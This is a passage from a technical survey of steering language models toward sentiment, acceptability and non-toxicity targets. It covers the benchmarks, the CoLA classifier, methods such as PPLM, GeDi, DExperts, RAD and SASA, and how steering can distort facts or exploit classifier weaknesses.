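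To get prompts from outside that domain, Liu and colleagues cut sentences from web pages in half, kept openings of 4 to 10 tokens, and had GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings. A classifier then labelled each continuation positive or negative. An opening counted as neutral if 12 or 13 of its 25 continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if at least 24 were. The final test has 5,000 neutral prompts, 2,500 negative and 2,500 positive. A method's score is the average share of its continuations that the classifier labels positive.

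A prompt is "neutral" in this test if GPT-2 Large continued it with positive and negative text about equally often. The prompt itself need not be bland, and another model might not continue it as evenly. Luck also affects which prompts are selected. A prompt that leads to positive text 10% of the time will still get 25 negative continuations out of 25 in about 7% of cases. Liu and colleagues list GPT-2's positive rate on negative prompts as exactly 0.00%, almost certainly because they measured it on the same continuations they used to select the prompts. Fresh continuations would probably have scored a little higher without any steering.

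Steering is harder when the prompt's sentiment is the opposite of the target. When steered toward positive sentiment, the DExperts method produced positive text 94% of the time from neutral prompts but only 36% of the time from negative ones. When it was steered toward negative sentiment, 64% of its continuations of positive prompts were negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that turning a positive prompt negative is easier than the reverse, though they add that readers may find the sudden change unexpected.

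Continuing short openings with positive text is now too easy a task to distinguish the best methods. With MDLM, Dang and colleagues got 99.6% positive text by keeping the best of 64 samples. They measured success with the same classifier that supplied the reward, so this figure mostly reflects how often at least one of the 64 samples satisfied that classifier.

### Review language, wrong subjects and irony

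A steering method built from film reviews can bring film language into text about other subjects. Liu and colleagues tested this by generating text directly from their positive film-review model. In the hardest test, it turned negative prompts positive 44% of the time, more often than DExperts or any other method they tried. But its output had a perplexity of 64, compared with 29 for unsteered GPT-2, and they observed that it tended to steer every text towards films.

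The classifier that graded these texts may have favoured such language because it was also trained on SST. The steering models' positive and negative training sets total 9,613 reviews, exactly the number of sentences in the three parts of SST-2, so the steering models and the classifier shared much of their training data.

Printed samples from other methods also read like reviews. With a positive reward, Dang and colleagues' samples for "The chicken" include one describing the chicken as "extremely tender and flavorful" and a burger review with the words "I LOVE THEM!" Samples in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) include a recommendation of "a great horse to have for the family" and a complaint that a chicken "died on me after 8 months". These few samples can't show how common this is. *Bridging the Gap* tested this more directly by asking human raters how closely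 each text resembled a film review.

A method may produce review language without exploiting the classifier's errors. The tilted distribution favours positive text that is already likely under the base model, and much of the enthusiastic writing about chicken on the web is probably recipes and restaurant reviews. Even a perfect sampler with a perfect classifier might therefore produce reviews. A more specific prompt, or an extra reward for staying on the subject, would do more to prevent this than a better sentiment classifier.

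A single label for a whole text also doesn't show what the sentiment is about. Barbieri and colleagues treat identifying a writer's position on a given subject as a separate task, called stance detection. One of their examples is a tweet that defends feminism by calling its opponents sad people. The correct stance is "in favour", but the tone is hostile, and a sentiment reward can't distinguish the two. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues recorded what the sentiment in their generated texts referred to, so their success rates may include texts that praise the wrong thing.

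Irony is another separate task in *TweetEval*, with tweets such as "Leaving whilst its dark is fun. #not". The same kind of RoBERTa model that scored 72.6 on sentiment reached an F1 of only 61.7 on irony, compared with 74.7 on the validation tweets. This suggests that such models often miss irony, though it doesn't measure the sentiment classifier's error rate on ironic text. Negative prompts may make the problem worse. A complaint about a late train could naturally continue with "what wonderful service", which a classifier could easily count as positive. Liu and colleagues did not count such cases, though their human ratings of sentiment would have caught some of them.

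The evidence on relevance to the prompt is better. Liu and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,200 pairs of continuations, with three workers per pair, and asked which was more natural, relevant and logical as a sequel. When the aim was to turn negative prompts positive, the workers preferred DExperts to every rival, including unsteered GPT-2. In the opposite direction, a method called GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment but did much worse on relevance and fluency. Steering therefore doesn't have to make text less relevant, but it can, and sentiment scores don't measure relevance.

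### When a change of tone changes the facts

Changing the sentiment of a text can also change what it claims. In a small rewriting experiment, Liu and colleagues steered "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" towards negative sentiment, and the result described oat milk as toxic and bad for the environment. Summaries are useful for studying this problem because readers can compare them with the source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) did this in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers.

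They shift the tone of generated text by adding a multiple of a steering vector to the model's internal activations, without using a classifier as a reward. To compute the vector, they ran each model on 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences, averaged its activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They call the multiplier the steering strength, but it isn't comparable with the strength that defines a tilted distribution.

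Braun and colleagues measured sentiment with a neural classifier and VADER, a tool based on word lists and rules, both on a scale from −1 to 1. For news summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average of the two scores was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. An instruction to emphasise positive outcomes raised it to 0.27. Such instructions barely affected the quality of the text, and with larger models they worked about as well as steering. With both steering and an instruction, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At strengths above 2, every model's writing deteriorated, eventually into repeated words.

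Factual errors appeared at lower steering strengths. In a human evaluation of 25 news summaries per setting, Braun and colleagues counted statements that contradicted the source.

| Model and steered property | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

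Across both models, there were 26 contradictions in 100 summaries steered for sentiment, 15 in 100 steered for readability, and 5 in 50 unsteered ones. With counts this small, the difference between sentiment and readability could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that making a summary of bad news cheerful may require changing the facts, while simpler words can often express the same facts.

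One of the articles was about Finnair's flights over Ukraine after the crash of flight MH17. The unsteered summary by Llama 1B describes criticism of the airline on social media. At strength 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers", and a sentiment classifier would count that summary as a success.

Automatic quality measures can also miss such errors. For Llama 8B, similarity to human-written reference summaries stayed about the same between steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, even though the number of contradictions rose from 1 to 3 in one direction and to 4 in the other.

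## How is linguistic acceptability measured and used as a target?

Acceptability comes closest of the three rewards to a general measure of writing quality, and Singhal and colleagues use it as one, alongside perplexity. However, the training data comes from linguists who wanted to settle questions about grammar.

### What speakers accept

Linguists test theories of grammar by asking native speakers whether sentences sound right. English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", even if they can't name the rule it breaks. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), who give this example in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, call a sentence acceptable if native speakers judge it so, and grammatical if a particular theory's rules allow it.

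Grammaticality and acceptability usually coincide, but not always. The ordinary rules for relative clauses allow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Most readers reject the sentence anyway because they lose track of who did what.

Acceptability is also separate from truth and plausibility. "Madrid is the capital of France" is false and "My grandmother eats a piano every morning" is absurd, but both are acceptable English. Meaning can still affect acceptability. Linguists mark "Kim persuaded it to rain" as unacceptable because "persuade" needs an object that can be persuaded.

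### The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability

Ordinary writing contains few unacceptable sentences, so a classifier needs another source of them. Linguistics publications contain many, because linguists invent unacceptable sentences to show where a rule applies. Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 examples from 23 such publications to make the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). The sources include syntax textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and a 1967 dissertation on how questions are formed. About 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable.

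The labels are mostly the original linguists' own judgements. A few examples, under 3%, had an intermediate mark such as a question mark, and the team either dropped these or counted them as unacceptable. It also removed four kinds of bad sentence:

- sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour"
- sentences that are fine in themselves but can't have the meaning the linguist intended
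- violations of schoolbook rules, such as ending a sentence with a preposition
- sentences with impossible words, such as "This train is arrivable"

The remaining bad sentences tend to resemble good ones closely and to fail for one identifiable reason, as "Maryann should leaving" does.

To check how far other speakers share the linguists' judgements, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, judge 200 of the sentences. The majority verdict matched the CoLA label 87% of the time, so a classifier that matched every label would disagree with this panel on about one sentence in eight. The team attributes one or two points of the 13% disagreement to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. On average, each student agreed with the majority 93% of the time, so the students were closer to one another than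 to the published labels.

### Why accuracy misleads

Because most CoLA sentences are acceptable, a program that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no labels vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated labels score 0 on average, however unbalanced the classes are. Let TP be the number of acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts and FN the number it rejects, and let TN be the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects and FP the number it accepts. Then

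MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here are three invented classifiers on 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable.

| Classifier | Acceptable sentences accepted | Unacceptable sentences rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Lenient | 68 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 80% | 0.49 |
| Stricter | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 0.57 |

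For the lenient classifier, the formula gives (68 × 12 − 18 × 2) / √(86 × 70 × 30 × 14), which is 780 / 1,590. For the first classifier, the denominator is zero, so the MCC is set to 0 by convention. The lenient and stricter classifiers have the same accuracy, but the lenient one accepts 18 of the 30 bad sentences and the stricter one only 6. In steering, that difference matters more than accuracy, because a sampler can fill its output with any kind of bad sentence that the classifier accepts.

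The best network that Warstadt and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 77% and an MCC of 0.34 on sentences from the publications it had learned from. The students' accuracy was only ten points higher, at 87%, but their MCC was more than double, at 0.71. On sentences from six publications outside its training data, the network's MCC fell to 0.28, so it had partly learned patterns specific to particular sources.

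Later models trained on far more text before training on CoLA labels, and they do much better. Microsoft's *roberta base*, a catalogue page for the RoBERTa model, lists a CoLA score of 63.6, which is an MCC of 0.636. Some constructions may still be hard. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) introduced a similar corpus of 10,020 Japanese sentences and found that language models handled relations between nearby words well but did worse when a word depended on a distant one.

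### From fluency check to reward

CoLA began as a test of what neural networks know about grammar. Researchers first applied it to text generation in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. A system can get the style and meaning right and still write bad English, so researchers need a third measure for fluency. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) surveyed 23 style transfer papers and found that only ten measured fluency, nine of them by perplexity. They objected that perplexity has no upper limit and that unnatural sentences made of common words tend to score well. They instead used a large RoBERTa model trained on CoLA.

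They also changed how the three measures combine. For each rewritten sentence, they multiply a style score of 0 or 1, a similarity score and an acceptability score of 0 or 1, then average the products over all sentences. A rewrite in the right style with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the classifier labels it acceptable and 0 otherwise.

Averaging each measure separately is easier to exploit. Krishna and colleagues showed this with a system that does no rewriting. It copied 40% of its inputs unchanged and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. When they combined the separate averages, it scored 58.9 on a formality task, while two published systems scored 58.7 and 58.5. Under the new rule, it scored 7.3 and the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

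To check the classifier, Krishna and colleagues ran it on human-written reference sentences. It accepted 89.7% of them on the formality task but only 79.1% on a task involving Shakespeare's English. Their own system scored 90.4% for fluency on the formality task, slightly above the human references, and at that level a higher score is no longer good evidence of better writing.

Other work soon adopted CoLA classifiers. *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scores the fluency of its paraphrases with a RoBERTa model trained on CoLA. Researchers working on detoxification, which rewrites toxic sentences as harmless ones, used Krishna and colleagues' whole scoring rule and compared automatic scores with human ones.

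The comparison comes from a Russian detoxification competition that some of the ParaDetox researchers organised. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, had no Russian version of CoLA, so they trained their fluency classifier on sentences they had damaged by replacing, deleting or shuffling words. They preferred a classifier to perplexity partly because its score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better, which makes it easy to multiply with the other two scores.

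Crowd workers then judged the same outputs. Overall, the automatic scores correlated only weakly with the human ones, and they were less reliable for the better systems. One likely reason is that the human and automatic fluency scores measured different things. The workers rated both the original comment and the rewrite, and a rewrite counted as fluent if it was no worse than the original. A rewrite that kept the original's spelling mistakes could therefore count as fluent, whereas the classifier scored the rewrite alone. Shuffled words are also a poor model of the mistakes a strong system makes.

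Some competitors had also optimised the automatic score. One team generated 20 rewrites of each comment and kept the one with the highest combined score, which is best-of-20 sampling with acceptability as one factor in the reward. Another team added artificial sentences with very high automatic scores to its training data. Selecting for a score can raise it without improving human ratings as much, which may help explain why the scores were least reliable for the best systems.

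The problem extends beyond Russian. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, a study of detoxification in nine languages by Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, also describes automatic metrics as often correlating poorly with human judgement. Human ratings remain the ideal, but *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) points out that they are costly.

### The classifier used in steering

Steering experiments mostly take their acceptability reward from *roberta-base-CoLA* (2020), a free classifier from TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking language classifiers, usually by searching for inputs they get wrong. *roberta-base-CoLA* is a RoBERTa model of the smaller "base" size, trained for five passes through CoLA's 8,551 training sentences. Its accuracy peaked after the first pass at 85.0%, or 887 of the 1,043 sentences in CoLA's development set.

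The download page gives no MCC. If about 70% of the development sentences are acceptable, an accuracy of 85.0% could mean an MCC anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.72, depending on how many of the 156 errors are good sentences rejected rather than bad ones accepted. Users therefore can't tell from the page how lenient the classifier is.

The classifier's accuracy is close to the 87% agreement between the student panel and the labels, so there may be little room for improvement on sentences like those in CoLA. But the students disagreed with the labels over doubtful cases, whereas the classifier could also misjudge sentences that every speaker would reject. The steering papers do not break down its errors.

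### Sentences in training, passages in use

The classifier learned from single, short sentences, such as "They can sing." The ten examples that Warstadt and colleagues drew at random from the training set average about eight words, and the longest have 14. In steering, it has to score passages several times as long. Singhal and colleagues use texts of 50 tokens, as do Dang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues use 128. Lee and colleagues describe the reward as the probability that a sentence is grammatically correct, but most of the samples they print contain several sentences.

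CoLA has no rule for combining judgments of individual sentences into a score for a passage, so a classifier trained on it doesn't learn one. If a passage has four sentences and each independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, all four will be acceptable only 66% of the time. Someone has to decide whether a four-sentence passage with one unacceptable sentence should score near 0, near 0.75 or near 1.

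Many of the passages are also incomplete. MDLM generates text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues keep only the first 50, which will usually end mid-sentence. One of Lee and colleagues' samples, steered for acceptability, stops at "assure people that they're". Judged strictly as a sentence, that ending is unacceptable, although it could begin an acceptable one.

The classifier seems to accept texts that end mid-sentence. Singhal and colleagues also scored 50-token texts from GPT-2 Medium, and 87.6% counted as acceptable, although most of them must break off too. Unsteered MDLM scored only 28.9% at the same length, so the classifier does separate fluent passages from clumsy ones to some extent, even though it was never trained on passages.

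Acceptability may be a less reliable target for longer texts. When Dang and colleagues steered MDLM on 128-token texts, the success rate for acceptability fell from 89.7% with 32 particles to 78.7% with 256, although more particles should help or at least do no harm. In the same test, the success rate for toxicity rose from 90.3% to 98.7%, and the rate for sentiment stayed near 99%. The classifier may score long drafts erratically, in which case a larger set of particles gives the sampler more chances to pick a draft with a misleadingly high score. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the sampler itself could be responsible.

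CoLA also doesn't cover invented words, such as "cofficial", which appears twice in a sample about journalism that Lee and colleagues steered for acceptability. Warstadt and colleagues left sentences with impossible words out of CoLA and replaced rare words with common ones, because the networks of the time could not process words outside a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa can process "cofficial" by splitting it into pieces, but its CoLA training included no examples of a sentence that is bad because a word in it doesn't exist.

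A simple fix would be to split each passage into sentences, drop the last one if it is unfinished, and use the lowest remaining score as the reward. Each input would then resemble the training data, and a single bad sentence could lower the reward. This would require several classifier calls per passage and would still miss faults that span sentences, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

### Other ways to judge acceptability

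Training a classifier is useful because the raw probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a poor measure of acceptability. That probability falls with every added word and with every rare one. Suppose that, in a given sentence, a model gives "cat" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "ocelot" 1 in 100,000. The sentence with "ocelot" is a hundred times less probable but just as acceptable.

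One correction compares each word's probability in context with its overall frequency. Suppose "cat" makes up 1 in 10,000 words and "ocelot" 1 in a million. If the context makes each word ten times as likely as usual, both get the same score. A measure called SLOR takes the logarithm of this ratio for every word and averages over the sentence. Warstadt and colleagues tested another measure, which divides the logarithm of each word's probability in context by the logarithm of its frequency, reverses the sign, and keeps only the value for the worst word. The second measure suits passages better because longer text dilutes a single error in an average but not in a minimum.

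The worst-word measure, computed with a language model from 2018, reached an MCC of 0.25 on familiar publications and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, while the best classifier trained on CoLA scored 0.34 and 0.28. Training on the labels helped much less on the unfamiliar sources, and steered text is even less familiar. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the gap between them may be a different size now.

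Probability also has a drawback specific to steering. If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which only shifts probability toward text that was already likely. A different model's probability would add information, but without a correction for word frequency it would again give higher scores to common words, which Krishna and colleagues complained about.

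Minimal pairs avoid the need for corrections. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not, such as "What did John fry?" and "What did John fry the potato?" A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP is a benchmark made of such pairs. People may also find pairs easier to judge. Warstadt and colleagues note that an earlier study using pairs found closer agreement with published judgements than their own study of single sentences did. Minimal pairs can help researchers choose a judge, but they can't serve as a reward by themselves because a newly generated text has no partner to compare it with.

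A general language model can also judge acceptability if its prompt describes the task. The prompt could include instructions to ignore an unfinished ending, count invented words as errors and judge the passage as a whole, none of which a classifier would learn from CoLA. The model would be slower than a small classifier, and its verdicts would depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Acceptable text that is not worth reading

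Even a perfect acceptability classifier would accept a lot of bad writing. "They can sing" is acceptable, and so is every sentence in a passage that repeats it ten times. A passage can also contradict itself from one sentence to the next without breaking a rule of grammar. Training on CoLA can hardly teach a classifier to detect these faults, because its examples are single sentences and Warstadt and colleagues removed those whose only fault was an odd scenario.

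Some samples steered for acceptability are mostly grammatical but say almost nothing. One of Lee and colleagues' texts promises in-depth coverage of video games, lists "the different games modes, the different environments, characters, and the different objects", and then recommends "my pictures page". Apart from "games modes", its grammar is mostly sound. Lee and colleagues did not count how many of their texts are like this.

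Singhal and colleagues found little sign that steering for acceptability increases repetition. When they steered SSD-LM, another diffusion language model, for acceptability, the share of texts that the classifier accepts rose from 68.3% to 95.7%, while distinct-2, which measures the variety of word pairs, fell only from 83% to 80%. Steering the same model towards low perplexity under GPT-2 reduced distinct-2 to 73%. The perplexity reward therefore encouraged repetition more than the acceptability reward did, at least in 50-token texts with four particles.

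Acceptability and perplexity improve fairly independently of each other. The acceptability reward raised MDLM's success rate from 28.9% to 69.8% but lowered perplexity only from 85.3 to 73.6, which is about five times GPT-2 Medium's. A reward based on three-word sequences cut perplexity to 40.3 but raised the success rate only to 37.0%. Either the classifier accepts much text to which GPT-2 XL assigns low probability, or GPT-2 XL penalises unusual but well-formed text. Human ratings of acceptability or of whether the text makes sense could help decide between these explanations, but none of the three steering papers reports any.

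The evaluation also lacks a held-out classifier for acceptability, so part of the rise from 28.9% to 69.8% could come from text that the steering classifier wrongly labels acceptable. Another classifier trained on CoLA would probably make many of the same mistakes.

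## How are left-to-right language models steered towards these targets?

At each step, a left-to-right model computes hidden states from the text so far and turns them into a probability for every possible next token. A steering method can change the hidden states or adjust the probabilities. Researchers tested the methods from before 2025 largely on GPT-2 and now use them mostly as baselines, though newer methods still borrow parts of them.

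### Gradients through the hidden states

PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, changes the model's hidden states. A language model stores numbers for each token it processes and uses them in later steps. PPLM adds a one-layer classifier that takes the hidden states as input and estimates the probability of an attribute such as positive sentiment. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the stored numbers would raise that probability fastest. PPLM makes 3 to 10 small changes in that direction, and the model then recomputes its next-token probabilities and samples a token.

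Without constraints, this procedure soon produces nonsense that gets a high classifier score. PPLM therefore penalizes moving the next-token distribution away from the original, and draws each token from a weighted geometric mean of the original and modified distributions. It also generates several texts, discards repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest classifier score.

Much of PPLM's success on sentiment came from the final selection among generated texts. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered GPT-2 texts, in 41.5% when the classifier chose among several unsteered texts, and in 39.6% with gradient steering alone. Combining gradient steering with selection raised this to 73.7%. Gradient steering alone also lowered the judges' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, while perplexity barely changed (42.1 to 41.8) and distinct-2 fell from 0.75 to 0.70.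 With selection added, fluency was 3.29, perplexity 46.6 and distinct-2 0.77.

For detoxification, PPLM moves against the gradient of a classifier trained on Jigsaw data. On prompts optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third (from 8% to 10%).

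PPLM's main drawback is that it is slow, because every token requires several backward passes through the whole model. With GPT-2 XL and ten updates per token, it took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) reported these timings in *GeDi*, and their own method took 0.095 seconds per token.

### Comparing wanted and unwanted text

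GeDi avoids gradients by using a second, smaller language model trained on text that begins with a class label. At each generation step, this model runs once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. Bayes' rule turns the two sets of token probabilities into the probability that the text so far, plus each candidate token, belongs to the wanted class. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this class probability raised to a power above 1, and filters out tokens with low class probabilities. Two runs score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate.

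The comparison also cancels whatever the two classes have in common. Models of positive and negative film reviews both make "cinematic" more likely in any context, so the word gets little advantage. Krause and colleagues found that their film-review model tended to turn other subjects into reviews when it generated text directly. When they used it to guide GPT-2 XL instead, it controlled the tone of passages that still read like books.

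DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses two separately fine-tuned models. The "expert" p₊ has learned from wanted text and the "anti-expert" p₋ from unwanted text. For a partial text s and a candidate token v, the steered probability is

p̃(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · (p₊(v | s) / p₋(v | s))^α

where p is the base model and α sets the strength. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum. Suppose the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", only three tokens are possible, and α is 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for toxicity. The probabilities here are invented.

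| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × ratio² | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.02 |
| his | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.875 | 0.79 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.19 |

DExperts lowers the probability of "her" in this context because the anti-expert assigns it a higher probability than the expert does. A filter for offensive vocabulary would let this harmless word through.

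Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the anti-expert gives it 0.00001, the squared ratio is 10,000, which is enough to make a word that makes no sense in context a leading candidate. DExperts therefore first discards every token outside the base model's nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

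Liu and colleagues tested all three methods on GPT-2 Large. The toxicity test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each, scored by Perspective. The sentiment test used neutral, positive and negative web prompts that the team had built. Each perplexity and distinct-2 column applies to the target column before it.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Positive texts, neutral prompts | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
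|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 50.0% | 29.3 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 32.6 | 0.86 | 52.7% | 142.1 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 60.0 | 0.84 | 86.0% | 58.4 | 0.80 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 94.5% | 45.8 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 38.2 | 0.82 | 94.6% | 42.1 | 0.83 |

PPLM ran on only a tenth of the prompts because it was slow, and it barely changed either target. GeDi worked but more than doubled perplexity in the toxicity test. DExperts changed both targets more than GeDi did and raised perplexity less. It cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to about 13% with either size of expert, so a small model can steer a larger one.

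The experts also need little data. When trained on about 650 toxic comments, they lowered toxicity about as much as GeDi did. They can also steer a model whose weights are private. OpenAI's API returned only the 100 most likely next tokens from GPT-3 Ada, and reweighting those lowered the model's expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

### Predicting how a partial text will end

DExperts requires two language models for every new property, and a classifier is easier to come by. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, showed how to use one at each step. If a is the wanted property, Bayes' rule gives

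p(v | s, a) ∝ p(v | s) · P(a | s, v)

where P(a | s, v) is the probability that the finished text will have property a if v comes next. With an exact predictor, this rule samples exactly from the base model's texts that have the property. FUDGE needs nothing from the base model except its next-token scores, and it can combine predictors for several properties. Yang and Klein tested it on rhyming couplets, topics and the formality of translations, and none of those tasks is one of the three targets here.

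A classifier trained only on whole texts can't supply P(a | s, v). An ordinary sentiment classifier will probably label the opening "I expected to hate this film, but" negative, though most reviews that begin this way are positive.

A reward model can learn to score unfinished text by training on every prefix of each labelled text, with each prefix given the label of the whole text. If 80% of the training reviews that begin with a given prefix are positive, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.8.

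Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, trains its reward model in this way, giving longer prefixes more weight. The reward model is a modified GPT-2 Small that processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computations when a token is added. A classifier such as BERT, in which each word's representation also depends on later words, would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. At each step, RAD appends each of the k most likely tokens to the text so far and predicts the final reward. It then multiplies that prediction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the token's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability.

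These predictions differ from the ideal value V of a partial text in two ways. They reflect how the people who wrote the training data finished their texts, and the base model may finish them differently. They are also plain averages, whereas V weights very good possible endings more heavily because later steering can favour them.

Zhao and colleagues address both problems in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). They train a "twist function" to estimate E[exp(r(x)/β) | s], the quantity inside V. Their main training method raises the twist function's value on partial texts drawn approximately from the tilted distribution and lowers it on partial texts that the current twist function makes likely. These changes cancel out once the two groups of texts are alike.

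The sampler extends several partial texts, called particles, by one token each, then copies or drops them according to how much their twist values changed. If four particles' values change by factors of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sampler keeps on average two copies of the first, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others. At the last step, the true reward replaces the estimate. A poor twist function therefore wastes particles but, if there are enough of them, does not change the target distribution. FUDGE and RAD have no such correction, so errors in their predictors directly affect the text.

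The same framework can measure how close any sampler gets to its target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* derives upper and lower bounds on log Z, the logarithm of the total weight in the tilted distribution, and uses them to bound the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target. In one direction, the divergence grows when the sampler produces texts that the target rarely would. In the other, it grows when the sampler misses texts that the target often would produce, a failure that a success rate can't detect. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is hard to get when high-reward texts are rare.

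### Making the prediction cheaper

RAD runs its reward model on every candidate token, so considering 20 candidates means processing 20 tokens for each one kept. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) reduces this to one. Its model converts the text so far into a list of several hundred numbers, h, and computes a baseline score for the text and a correction for each candidate. It calculates each correction by multiplying h with a learned matrix and the list of numbers that represents the token. One run gives scores for the whole vocabulary, as in GeDi.

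The shortcut limits which rewards the model can represent. The rewards can be laid out in a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every next token. RAD can fill each cell separately, but the model with the shortcut must build the table from a number of patterns no greater than the length of h. One pattern would be enough if each word were good or bad regardless of context, but a rule about which surnames may follow which first names could need as many patterns as there are names.

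Troshin and colleagues approximated the rewards in the Jigsaw comments and in Amazon reviews to find out how many patterns the usual targets need. With 255 patterns, the mean squared error was 0.000034 for toxicity and 0.00034 for sentiment, compared with 0.046 and 0.49 for predicting zero everywhere. The tables that RAD had learned were also simpler than its design allowed. This simplicity may be due to the data as much as to toxicity itself, because most long beginnings occur only once, and a row with a single known cell is easy to fill.

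The model that needs less compute performs almost as well as RAD. On the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large, a version trained to imitate RAD's predictions reached nearly the same toxicity as RAD at each level of perplexity. A version trained directly on the labels was slightly less fluent when toxicity was low. On sentiment, the version trained to imitate RAD did slightly better than RAD itself. Troshin and colleagues suggest that RAD's predictions are easier to learn from because texts that start with the same few words can have conflicting labels in the raw data. They rescored the older methods with the current version of Perspective, and a downloadable toxicity classifier ranked the methods in the same order.

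Steering can also work without a separate reward model. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASA, which uses the base model's own hidden states to detect toxicity. SASA passes about 2 million Jigsaw comments through the model and records the hidden state at the last token of each. It treats the toxic and non-toxic states as two clouds of points with the same shape. The best boundary between two such clouds is a flat surface, and its position can be calculated from the two averages and the shared spread, without a training loop. SASA counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity label is above zero, so one objecting rater is enough, whereas DExperts required at least half the raters to agree.

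During generation, SASA measures how far each candidate token would place the text on the non-toxic side of the boundary. It rescales these distances so that they sum to one, multiplies them by a strength parameter and adds them to the logits. Ko and colleagues prove that this gives the best trade-off between expected distance and KL divergence from the base model. But the proof covers only one token at a time, and the best choice for the next token may not be the best for the whole text, which is why Zhao and colleagues learned V.

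Ko and colleagues ran RAD and SASA on Llama-2 7B. They measured toxicity with Perspective and perplexity with Llama-2 70B, but did not measure diversity. The "challenging" prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts and reliably led older models to produce toxic text.

| Method and strength | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Expected maximum toxicity, challenging prompts | Perplexity |
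|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.323 | 5.14 | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| RAD, 100 | 0.217 | 5.65 | 0.684 | 5.92 |
| RAD, 300 | 0.167 | 6.08 | 0.550 | 6.86 |
| RAD, 500 | 0.143 | 6.41 | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| SASA, 10 | 0.286 | 5.83 | 0.829 | 5.72 |
| SASA, 50 | 0.188 | 7.01 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
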